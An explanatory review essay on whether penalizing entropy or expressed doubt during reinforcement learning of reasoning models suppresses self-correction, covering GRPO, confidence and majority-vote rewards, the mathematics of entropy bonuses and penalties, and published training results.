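# Does penalizing uncertainty in reinforcement learning suppress backtracking and self-correction?

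## What is being penalized and what might be lost

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought often contains remarks like "wait" or "let me check", after which the model sometimes backtracks, meaning it abandons its line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Some methods also reward certainty, because hesitant working is long and costs money to generate, and because a model's own certainty is an easily obtained training signal when nobody has an answer key. Rewarding certainty may, however, suppress hesitation that was useful.

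*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace that illustrates the kind of self-correction that might be lost. A version of the open model Qwen3-8B is given a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The task is to find r² as a fraction, where r is the radius of the smallest sphere that can contain any rectangular box with surface area 54 and volume 23. The sphere must be as wide as the longest diagonal among these boxes, but the model starts by looking for the shortest. It finds two candidate boxes, with squared diagonals of about 41.1 and 32.7, and then writes, "Wait, wait a second! I think I made a critical mistake here." It goes back to the question, works out that one sphere has to hold every box, and switches to the longest diagonal, which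 gives the correct answer, r² = 657/64.

Without the doubt, nothing would force the model to stop, because the arithmetic up to that point is sound. It would take the smaller number, divide by four and get an r² of about 8.2, and each step would look fine on its own. The model could still turn back if it noticed that the exact value is irrational when the answer should be a fraction. Kim and colleagues call this reactive correction, because it follows a visible contradiction, and they call correction that starts from doubt alone proactive.

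### How a model picks words, and what entropy measures

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here the actions are tokens and the model is the policy.

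Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose the model is about to write either "so" or "wait", each with a probability of 50 percent. The entropy of that choice is 1 bit, using base-2 logarithms. If the split is 95 to 5, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. (Most papers use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.20 instead.) If the next token is certain, the entropy is zero. Policy entropy is the average entropy over all positions in the text.

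In this example, the model still samples "wait" once in twenty attempts when the odds are 95 to 5, but only once in a thousand when they are 99.9 to 0.1. Training that learns only from the model's own samples will then hardly ever include what follows "wait".

Entropy, though, measures how spread out the whole distribution is, not how close the decision is between the top tokens, as *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. If one token has a probability of 60 percent and the other 40 percent is spread evenly over a thousand tokens, the entropy is almost 5 bits, five times that of the coin flip, even though no other token comes close to the first.

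Average token entropy also differs from the entropy of whole answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) works out this distinction in detail. If a model has four equally likely solutions to a problem, two wrong and two right by different methods, the entropy over whole solutions is 2 bits. Training can reduce this to 1 bit by eliminating both wrong solutions, or by eliminating one wrong solution and one right one. In the first case the model always succeeds, but in the second it still fails half the time and has lost a correct method. When Yu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with six different objectives, token entropy was higher in wrong answers than in right ones at all twelve endpoints they display. Some of the uncertainty that training removes may therefore well be worth removing, although this evidence is only suggestive because each configuration had a single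 training run.

### Training on right answers

Reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on an automatic check of the final answer. A mathematical result must match the known one, or a program must pass its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version trained this way with only a formatting reward added. Although that model was not rewarded for hesitating, its use of "wait" during reflection jumped at one point in training. Its accuracy on AIME math problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the whole run, but this does not establish that either change caused the other.

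The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of complete answers, called rollouts. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout did than the other rollouts for the same prompt. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage, within limits that keep a single update from changing the model too much.

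DeepSeek used groups of sixteen rollouts, but four are enough to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose that on the box problem, rollout A makes a mistake, writes "wait" and corrects itself, while B goes straight to the right answer. C and D minimize the diagonal and get the answer wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A and B each get an advantage of +1, and C and D each get −1.

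Training now makes everything in A more probable, including the mistake and the "wait" that follows it. Plain GRPO has no term for doubt. The word "wait" becomes more probable if it occurs more in right answers than in wrong ones to the same question, and less probable if the reverse holds. If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) stresses.

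### Four ways to penalize uncertainty

An entropy penalty subtracts something for spread-out token probabilities. Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, leave the reward for wrong answers alone. From the score of a correct answer they subtract the average entropy of the thinking phase, less the average entropy of the final answer. Put that into the worked group, with an invented penalty of 0.4 for the hesitant rollout A and 0.1 for the direct rollout B:

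| Rollout | Plain reward | Advantage | Reward with entropy penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: errs, doubts, recovers | 1 | +1.00 | 0.6 | +0.58 |
| B: goes straight to the right answer | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | +1.35 |
| C: wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |
| D: wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |

Rollout A still receives positive credit, but less than half as much as B. The penalty has a stronger effect on an easier problem where all four rollouts are right, three of them like B and one like A. Plain GRPO would give all four an advantage of zero. With the penalty, the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the difference. The three direct answers receive +0.58 and the hesitant one receives −1.73. Plain GRPO assigns the same advantages when three answers are right and the fourth is wrong, so the penalty treats the hesitant but correct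 answer as a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the general effect that questions with little variation in reward produce larger advantages.

Applying the penalty only to correct answers therefore does not make it harmless, although designers adopt this restriction as a safeguard. *ETR* (2026), which rewards a particular trend in entropy during reasoning, has the same restriction. A wrong answer scores −1, and a correct one scores 1 plus the entropy term.

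A confidence reward scores an answer by the model's own certainty, or by its agreement with the model's other answers, without checking whether it is correct. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys several versions. The simplest is the negative of the average token entropy. Entropy penalties use the same quantity, but alongside a reward based on an answer key. Another version treats the most common answer in the group as correct. If three of the four rollouts had minimized the diagonal and agreed on a result, this reward would have trained the model to repeat the error.

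A stability reward favors reasoning that does not change direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) bases its reward on the share of intermediate points at which the model already favors its final answer, and on how late in the trace it last favors a different one. Rollout A, which switches answers near the end, would score poorly on both measures. *StaRPO* (2026) adds two weighted stability terms to an ordinary correctness reward, so steady reasoning toward a wrong answer is rewarded less than it would be under the first method.

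A doubt penalty directly penalizes words that express uncertainty. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) listed ten such words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps". Wherever the model wrote one, they set the advantage to −0.5 unless it was already lower. In the worked group, each "wait" in rollout A would receive −0.5 while the tokens around it received +1. They did this to test the effect of suppressing such words, not to recommend it as a training method.

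The term "entropy regularization" can mislead here, because in the classical literature it means rewarding entropy rather than penalizing it. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) gives the standard objective, which adds an entropy bonus, αH, to the reward at each step, with α greater than zero. The bonus encourages the agent to keep exploring instead of settling on the first thing that works. An entropy penalty subtracts this term instead. When a paper reports that entropy regularization helped a reasoning model, it is worth checking whether it used a bonus or a penalty.

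### Entropy, written doubt and a change of course

Discussions of "uncertainty" in reasoning models tend to conflate the spread of the token probabilities, the doubt a model expresses in words, and an actual change in the direction of its reasoning. In the box problem, all three plausibly occurred within a few lines, but each can occur without the others.

The easiest case is entropy that reflects a choice of wording rather than doubt about the mathematics. A model that is equally likely to begin a sentence with "so" or "therefore" has one bit of entropy at that position. Kim and colleagues make a related point about the box-problem models and their relatives, which is that token entropy describes confidence in the next token, not in the answer. In an example they plot for two models, entropy fell at a similar rate during the reasoning whether the solution was right or wrong.

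A model can express doubt in writing when its token entropy is low and it doesn't change course. Suppose a model almost always writes "wait, let me double-check" after a result. If the probability of "wait" at that point is 99 percent, there is almost no entropy, and if the check merely repeats the calculation, the model doesn't change course either. This example may be extreme, but empty checks are common. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90 percent of the reflections after the first candidate answer left that answer unchanged, and usually less than 2 percent changed it from wrong to right. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls checks that simply affirm the preceding step "self-affirmation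 reflections" and treats them as waste.

These figures are evidence against treating every "wait" as a sign of self-correction. However, Kang and colleagues count only what follows a complete candidate answer, so their figures exclude repairs like the one in the box problem, which came before the model had a candidate answer.

A model can also correct an error without saying so. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, took correct working on school word problems from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, changed a number in it, and had the same model continue. Sometimes the model pointed out the error and fixed it, and sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. The errors were planted and the models are old, so this establishes only that silent correction is possible. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not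 Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for silent corrections of the models' own errors that found none, except on problems the models had probably seen in training.

Doubt words are also a rough marker because models can use synonyms. When Kim and colleagues blocked nine of these words during generation, the models sometimes wrote "hold on" or "let me verify" and continued checking. In those cases, a drop in the count of "wait" would mostly reflect a change in vocabulary rather than less doubt.

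So a fall in one of these quantities is weak evidence of a fall in another. A method can lower entropy by making the model more consistent in choosing between synonyms, or remove hundreds of words of doubt that had no effect, without much loss to the model's reasoning.

### Genuine correction and the three questions

Penalizing uncertainty would do harm if it suppressed genuine correction, in which doubt changes what the model writes next and makes a right answer more likely. A model that doubts a correct result and talks itself into a wrong one has not corrected anything. Even when a trace goes from wrong to right after a "wait", the "wait" may not be responsible, since the model might have turned back anyway. To find out, one can cut the trace just before the doubt and have the model continue many times with the remark and many times without it. If six in ten continuations succeed with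 the remark and two in ten without it, the remark helped. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish written doubt, which is information that can influence later tokens, from correction, which is an action the model may or may not then take.

These distinctions divide the general worry about penalizing uncertainty into questions that need different evidence. Nearly all the public evidence comes from small open models solving mathematics problems. *PEAR*, for instance, trained models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. These results may not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy, or for tasks without a single checkable answer.

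Penalizing uncertainty may make models commit prematurely, settling on an answer before checking alternatives that were worth checking. Huang and colleagues expect a model with low entropy to commit earlier, and they regard this as a gain in efficiency. Their models' responses became 37.8 to 59.4 percent shorter, while accuracy fell by less than 1 percent. Kim and colleagues' paper on self-distillation describes the same tendency as a danger, because a model that settles on a wrong hypothesis without expressing uncertainty has little room to recover. Both could be right, on problems of different difficulty. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the penalty, interrupt its reasoning at regular points, and measure when the answer becomes fixed and how often that answer is wrong. Pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves, would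 also help. If it falls while single-answer accuracy holds steady, the model has probably lost alternatives that it used to find.

A better test of whether penalizing uncertainty removes real self-correction is to give the model the same flawed reasoning before and after training and compare how often it recovers. Using the same flaws matters because a trained model may correct itself less only because it makes fewer mistakes. Counting doubt words can't answer the question, for the reasons above, and neither can final accuracy alone. The test should include both flaws that lead to an open contradiction and flaws that don't, since a model could lose proactive correction while still correcting itself reactively.

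The third question is whether penalizing uncertainty removes the visible doubt that people rely on when they check the reasoning. This could happen even if the answers to the other two questions were reassuring. A model that repairs its errors silently, or that is usually right and always sounds sure, gives a reader no hint of which answers to double-check. Testing this requires giving people, or a monitoring program, traces from before and after the training and measuring how well they pick out the wrong answers. Measuring the model's calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right, would also help, because written doubt is useful to a checker only if it appears more often where the model is wrong.

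## What the mathematics of entropy predicts

Mathematics can show in which direction an uncertainty penalty pushes a model and at which choices it pushes hardest, but not how much uncertainty helps a real model on a real problem. Each result below assumes some quantity of this kind, and how far to trust the result depends mostly on that assumption.

### Why an entropy bonus delays commitment

Researchers first worked out this theory for the entropy bonus, the opposite of a penalty. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) credits Williams and Peng with the first study of the bonus's effects, in 1991. The approach became known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and Haarnoja and colleagues helped popularize it in 2018.

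For a single decision, write Q(a) for the reward an agent can expect after action a, and π(a) for the probability that it takes that action. The agent maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) + \alpha H(\pi)$$

Without the second term, the best policy always takes the action with the highest Q. With it, setting the derivative to zero while keeping the probabilities summing to one gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

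Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0.5. With α = 0.5, the agent takes the better one 73 percent of the time, and with α = 0.1, it does so 99.3 percent of the time. No action's probability drops to zero, so an agent that has underestimated the second action will still try it occasionally and can correct its estimate.

The entropy bonus is strongest when an action's probability is close to zero. Moving a small amount of probability from action b to action a changes the entropy by ln(π(b)/π(a)) per unit moved, which grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero.

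The same thing is visible in the course of training. Cen and colleagues, in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, derive the update for one algorithm, the natural policy gradient. For a single decision and a step size η, it comes to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a)^{\,1-\eta\alpha}\,\exp(\eta\,Q(a))$$

Because the exponent on the old probability is below one, preferences that no reward supports fade. If two actions are equally good but the agent initially chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, then with ηα = 0.1 the split is about 51% to 49% after twenty updates.

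Ahmed and colleagues tested the entropy bonus on a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. They calculated the gradient exactly, so sampling noise could not explain a failure. Without the bonus, about a quarter of the random starting policies ended at the lesser reward. When they added the bonus and shrank it during training, none did. Around the lesser solution, the objective without the bonus was almost flat and none of the directions they tried increased it, but many did once the bonus was added.

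The benefit depends on the task, though. In two simulated walking tasks, Ahmed and colleagues found that more random policies ended with two to eight times the reward of the least random ones. In a third, rather similar task, randomness made hardly any difference to the final reward. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Ruipeng Zhang et al., 2025) warns that maximizing entropy can mislead training in challenging control problems.

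### Reversing the sign

An entropy penalty replaces α with −λ, so the exponent in the update becomes 1 + ηλ, which is greater than one. Each update now strengthens the agent's existing preferences, even without a difference in reward. With ηλ = 0.1, the same two equally good actions, starting at 60% and 40%, reach 94% and 6% after twenty updates, solely because the agent initially favored one of them.

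In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either an entropy penalty or an entropy bonus, and compared the results with plain GRPO. As predicted, entropy collapsed most with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, less with plain GRPO, and less again with bonus coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002.

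To see what this means for doubt, take a fork at which a model can either write "wait" and check its work or carry straight on. (This is an illustration with invented numbers.) The model doubts with probability p, and doubting raises its chance of a right answer by Δ. If training subtracts λ times the entropy of the choice, it maximizes

$$p\Delta - \lambda H(p)$$

The slope of this expression in p is

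$$\Delta - \lambda \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

so doubt becomes more likely only if Δ exceeds λ ln((1−p)/p). With λ = 0.1, the thresholds are:

| How often the model doubts | Percentage points of accuracy that doubt must add |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69 |
| 2% | 39 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | −14 |

A model that expresses doubt at 20 percent of forks will keep doing so if doubt raises accuracy by more than 14 percentage points. At 2 percent of forks, doubt must raise accuracy by 39 points, which few habits could do. Above 50 percent, the threshold is negative, so the penalty reinforces doubt even if doubt slightly lowers accuracy.

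The penalty therefore suppresses rare behavior, so it suppresses doubt only where doubt is rare. It does not suppress a "wait, let me double-check" that a model writes automatically 99 percent of the time, even if the model checks nothing. It is probably more likely to suppress useful doubt. Kim and colleagues found that in models that learned well from hesitant example solutions, words like "wait" had lower probability and higher entropy than other tokens.

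An entropy penalty can also lead a model to settle on the worse habit. If doubt is worth 20 points and λ is still 0.1, the slope is zero at p ≈ 0.12. This is the lowest point of the curve, so training moves away from it on either side. A model that starts out doubting 15 percent of the time ends up always doubting, while one that starts at 10 percent ends up never doubting, although doubt would have helped it just as much. With an entropy bonus of the same size, the curve has a single peak at p ≈ 0.88, and training moves toward it from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

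When the model solves a problem whether or not it expresses doubt, Δ is zero, and any penalty makes doubt rarer wherever its probability is below one half. This would be harmless if the model could express doubt less often on easy problems without also doing so on hard ones.

The example exaggerates the pressure on a single fork. Methods often average entropy over the whole text, so each position in a thousand-token answer carries a thousandth of the weight. The threshold at p = 0.02 then shrinks from 39 points to 0.04 points. A penalty this weak matters mainly where doubt makes almost no difference to accuracy, or where GRPO magnifies the penalty, for example when all the answers in a group are right and only their entropy differs.

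The result also depends on how the penalty enters training. The slope above applies when the program differentiates the entropy itself, as Jin and colleagues did. It also applies to a reward based on the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Writing "wait" then gives a reward of λ ln p and carrying on gives λ ln(1−p), and the difference gives the same threshold. But PEAR, the method of Huang and colleagues, puts entropy into the reward as a plain number. At the fork, that number is the same whichever word the model writes next, so this reward discourages "wait" only if the text after it is more uncertain than the text the model would have written instead.

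### Why entropy falls without a penalty

Training on right answers alone usually lowers entropy too. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning*, show that many policy-gradient algorithms, the family to which GRPO belongs, do this naturally. The explanation is a covariance, which *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives in a few lines. Start from H = −Σ π ln π and differentiate with respect to training time. Changes in the probabilities must sum to zero, because the probabilities themselves always sum to one, and what remains is

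$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\,\text{Cov}\left(\ln \pi(a),\ \frac{d \ln \pi(a)}{dt}\right)$$

Entropy falls when the actions that gain are the ones that were already likely. In policy-gradient training, which actions gain depends on their advantages. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, use this to predict the change in entropy from one training step to the next. For the natural policy gradient it is

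$$H_{k+1} - H_k \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\ A(a)\big)$$

where A is the advantage and η the step size. (For the ordinary policy gradient, π(a)A(a) takes the place of A(a).)

At the fork, this works out to a change of

$$\eta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

When p = 0.2 and doubt gains 50 points, entropy rises by 0.11η. If doubt loses 50 points instead, entropy falls by the same amount. So a model learning to use a rare but helpful doubt becomes less predictable until it doubts half the time, and more predictable after that. An entropy penalty hinders this learning before that point and helps it afterward.

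*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) makes the same point about whole answers. Training makes the policy more peaked when the answers a model already favors tend to be right, and flatter when the unlikely answers tend to be right. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains the steady fall in entropy. On this account, a good part of that fall comes from the model giving more probability to answers that tend to be right.

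Researchers disagree about how well the formula fits real training. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance and the measured change in entropy matched exactly. Jin and colleagues recorded both quantities in five training setups and found only weak rank correlations between them. They suspect the mismatch comes from the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the network. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to its recent gradients. If they are right, the error comes from the step that infers changes in probability from advantages, because the first formula above is an identity. The formula that relies on that step would then predict the direction of the entropy change better than its size.

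Clipping in GRPO limits how far one update can raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage and, separately, how far it can lower that of a token with a negative advantage. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the limit on decreases raises entropy and the limit on increases lowers it even when rewards are random and the model has nothing to learn from them. Some of the fall in entropy in a real run may therefore come from the clipping settings rather than from which answers were right.

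### Rewarding agreement

An answer key at least keeps the covariance tied to correctness, which confidence rewards don't do. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about the effect of training on one such reward, majority voting, which gives a rollout 1 if its answer is the most common one in the group and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes this reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy.

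The best policy for such an objective has a known form. It multiplies the reference probability of each rollout by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If p is the total probability of all rollouts that end in the majority answer, one round changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each round multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^{1/β}. With β = 1, an answer with a 60 percent share has odds of 1.5, which rise to 4.1 after one round and 11.1 after two. Its share rises to 80 percent and then 92, whether or not the answer is correct. If six in ten rollouts on the box problem had minimized the diagonal, two rounds would have reduced the combined share of all other answers, including the right one, to 8 percent.

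He et al. prove that the majority answer's share keeps rising until it reaches 100 percent, which they call sharpening. Their first assumption is that the majority answer never changes. This is reasonable with very many rollouts, but they normally use eight. With only two possible answers, split 60 to 40, the less likely one wins a vote of eight outright 17 percent of the time and ties another 23 percent. Training therefore favors the less likely answer in some rounds, which could flip a narrow majority.

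They also assume that every update makes progress. As stated in the theorem, this means only that the share rises each time, which isn't enough, because the share could rise by smaller and smaller amounts and level off at 70 percent. The proof relies on the stronger assumption that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. A real update is a single gradient step and covers only part of that distance, so 60, 80, 92 is the fastest path the formula allows. If each step covered a tenth of the distance, the first would raise the share from 60 percent to 62. He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four problems with 1,024 rollouts each. The assumptions held, and the majority's share exceeded 98 percent after fifty steps.

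The result also depends on the choice of reference policy. The theorem resets the reference to the current policy in every round, so the model can drift any distance in small steps. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the formula would give 80 percent in every round. Keeping a model close to its starting point therefore protects against this kind of collapse, though it also limits what the model can gain.

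In the limit, majority voting preserves the original proportions among rollouts that end in the majority answer. If a third of these rollouts hesitated before training, a third still will afterward. Majority voting therefore doesn't penalize doubt itself. It removes rollouts that end in any other answer, and when the majority is wrong, these include every rollout that caught the mistake and fixed it.

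For rewards based on token certainty, He and colleagues offer only a sketch of a proof. The sketch assumes that a more probable answer always gets a higher reward, which then makes it more probable still. That holds when the reward is the probability of the answer. They also cover the average log-probability per token, and for that reward the assumption can fail when answers differ in length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make a more probable answer than a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, but the longer answer has the higher average and so gets the higher reward. Such a reward may favor long, predictable text over a short answer that the model is more likely to produce. A general tendency toward sharpening is plausible for these rewards, but the theorem covers only majority voting.

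### When occasional doubt is enough

Even if training makes doubt rarer, a model might get by on what is left. Kim and colleagues prove a proposition to this effect. Let Hₜ be the uncertainty about the final answer after t tokens. They assume that, as long as Hₜ is above some threshold η, every expression of doubt lowers it by at least δ, and that the model expresses doubt with a probability of at least ρ at each token. (Here η is a level of uncertainty, not a step size.) The expected number of tokens until uncertainty falls to the threshold is then at most

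$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

If such values of ρ and δ exist for every threshold, however low, uncertainty eventually vanishes, even without a visible contradiction to prompt a correction.

Suppose four answers are equally likely at the start, so H₀ is 2 bits, and set the threshold at 0.2 bits. If each doubt removes 0.05 bits and the model doubts once every hundred tokens, the bound is 3,600 tokens. Training that made doubt ten times rarer would raise it to 36,000. The model would still reach the threshold eventually, but developers limit how much a model may write. Jin and colleagues, for instance, cut off answers at 4,096 tokens when they trained a Llama model. So although the proposition requires only occasional doubt, a penalty that makes doubt rarer could stop a model from reaching the threshold within the token limit. The bound is an upper limit, though, and a model may need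 far fewer tokens.

The bound is also slightly too low because of a slip in the proof. Kim and colleagues treat the uncertainty at the stopping point as at least η, when by definition it is at most η. For example, if uncertainty starts at 1 bit, the threshold is 0.9 bits and the first token is certain to remove half a bit, the process stops after one token, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.2. Using H₀ alone as the numerator fixes the problem and gives 4,000 tokens in the example above. This correction does not affect the conclusion about eventual convergence.

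A much bigger issue is the assumption that doubt is informative, because nothing else in the proof concerns doubt. If one assumed that every comma removed δ bits of uncertainty, the same argument would prove that occasional commas are enough. Kim and colleagues support the assumption with experiments in which inserting a remark of doubt rescued some failed solutions. This shows that doubt helps sometimes, but the proposition needs it to help every time. In the reasoning models they examined, about three in four proactive doubts concerned reasoning that was correct.

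The proof also requires that no token ever increases uncertainty, which excludes some of the most useful doubt. A model that gives a wrong answer 95 percent probability and the right one 5 percent has an uncertainty of 0.29 bits. If "wait" brings it back to even odds, uncertainty rises to one bit, although the model is now much more likely to answer correctly. The proof could instead assume that uncertainty falls by ρδ per token on average, which allows some rises. The corrected bound would still hold for the first time uncertainty reached the threshold, but uncertainty could then rise again, so convergence would no longer be guaranteed.

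Most importantly, Hₜ measures how sure the model is, not whether it is right. Kim and colleagues define it from the model's own probabilities for each answer. A model that is certain the box problem calls for the shortest diagonal has zero uncertainty, so by this measure it has finished. The assumption about doubt covers only uncertainty above the threshold, so it doesn't apply here. Kim and colleagues describe the result as convergence toward the correct answer, but that also requires assuming that the model becomes sure only of true things. That assumption fails when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

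### What the theory leaves open

Most of these results concern tokens or whole answers, but premature commitment happens at the level of ideas. In a 1,000-token solution, 200 50/50 choices between synonyms add 0.2 bits per token to the average entropy, while one 50/50 choice between two methods adds only 0.001. A model could therefore lose its second method without noticeably changing the average.

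Measures of diversity don't necessarily help. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.89 with n-gram diversity, which measures how varied the word sequences in the answers are. But a model can also score well on n-gram diversity by alternating between "so" and "therefore". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes one setup in which entropy stayed up while accuracy only fluctuated, and others in which low entropy was a sign of productive learning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* asks whether entropy has any direct causal effect on performance.

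The policies in the proofs also differ from real networks. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* contains some of the strongest results in favor of the bonus. Without it, the distance to the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so cutting it to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps. With the bonus, the distance shrinks exponentially, so each further tenfold cut takes the same number of additional steps. But the proofs assume exact gradients and a tabular policy, which stores separate numbers for every situation. A language model rarely encounters the same partial solution twice, so a table would be useless. It has to use the same parameters for every text, so a change made for one affects others.

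*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* gives a formula for this spillover among rollouts to the same question:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi(y_i) = \eta \sum_j A_j\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

Here gᵢ is the direction to move the parameters to make rollout i more probable, and ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ is large when similar parameter changes would make both rollouts more probable. The probability of each rollout therefore depends on the advantages of all the others. If right and wrong rollouts are similar enough, and the wrong ones have larger gradients, training makes every rollout in the group less probable, including the right ones.

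The same algebra applies across questions. A penalty that removes doubt from easy problems, where it doesn't help, could also remove it from hard ones, where it added 20 points. Training on hard problems could equally preserve doubt on easy ones. Spillover can even be beneficial when training reinforces errors. He and colleagues found that entrenching errors on some problems could correct the answers to others. Which effect is larger depends on the products of these gradients in a particular network, and only training runs can show that.

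## Training that rewards only correct answers, with and without an entropy bonus

Judging the effect of an uncertainty penalty requires knowing how doubt and entropy develop without one. In the best-known run of this kind, DeepSeek's, the model's use of "wait" jumped although the program rewarded only right answers and correct formatting. The model may have reflected before training, only less often, so the jump doesn't prove that reinforcement learning taught it to reflect. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a base model, with no reinforcement learning, attempt the hardest problems of the 2024 AIME up to 2,048 times. The correct answers they picked out tended to be long and to contain reflection.

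Not every base model has a habit of reflection. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied ordinary reinforcement learning to Llama models, which stopped writing out intermediate steps within a few training iterations. Rewarding correct answers seems to amplify reflection where it already exists and helps, rather than create it.

### Doubt can grow or shrink

In their paper on self-distillation, Kim and colleagues counted doubt words before and after GRPO training on a varied set of about 14,000 mathematics problems. Their models included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering unless users turn off its thinking mode.

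| Starting model | Doubt words before training | Effect of GRPO on doubt words | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Many, about 180 per answer on fairly hard problems | Increase | AIME 2024: 54.7 to 56.0 percent |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Few | Large increase | AMC 2023, an easier competition: up about 36 points |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Even more than the first model | Decrease | Largely stable |

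GRPO reinforces words that are more common in right answers than in wrong ones, so training should move a model that expresses too much or too little doubt closer to the right amount. Kim and colleagues interpret their results this way and conclude that Qwen3-8B in thinking mode expressed more doubt than it needed.

The length limit may also have contributed. Training cut answers off at 20,480 tokens, and an answer that reached the limit before stating a result presumably got no reward. GRPO would then push a model that often writes too much toward shorter reasoning, even if that removed some useful doubt.

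The number of training questions matters as well. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off on 1, 64 or 512 questions, it used more doubt words on AIME problems the more questions it was trained on. Training repeatedly on the same few problems leaves a model with less uncertainty to express.

Entropy rose too, from 0.378 to 0.401 in the DeepSeek model and from 0.100 to 0.291 in Qwen3-8B without thinking. So rewarding only correct answers does not always lower entropy, though these runs used a looser clipping limit, which tends to keep entropy from falling. The runs also don't show whether either model corrected itself more often, because Kim and colleagues counted words and correct answers but not repaired mistakes.

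### Entropy collapse

In most published runs, entropy falls early in training. Cui and colleagues trained eleven base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73 percent of the entropy the models lost and 76 percent of the accuracy they gained. By step 800, the figures were 94 and 93 percent, so entropy and accuracy changed little in the last two-thirds of training.

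A simple curve fits these runs closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

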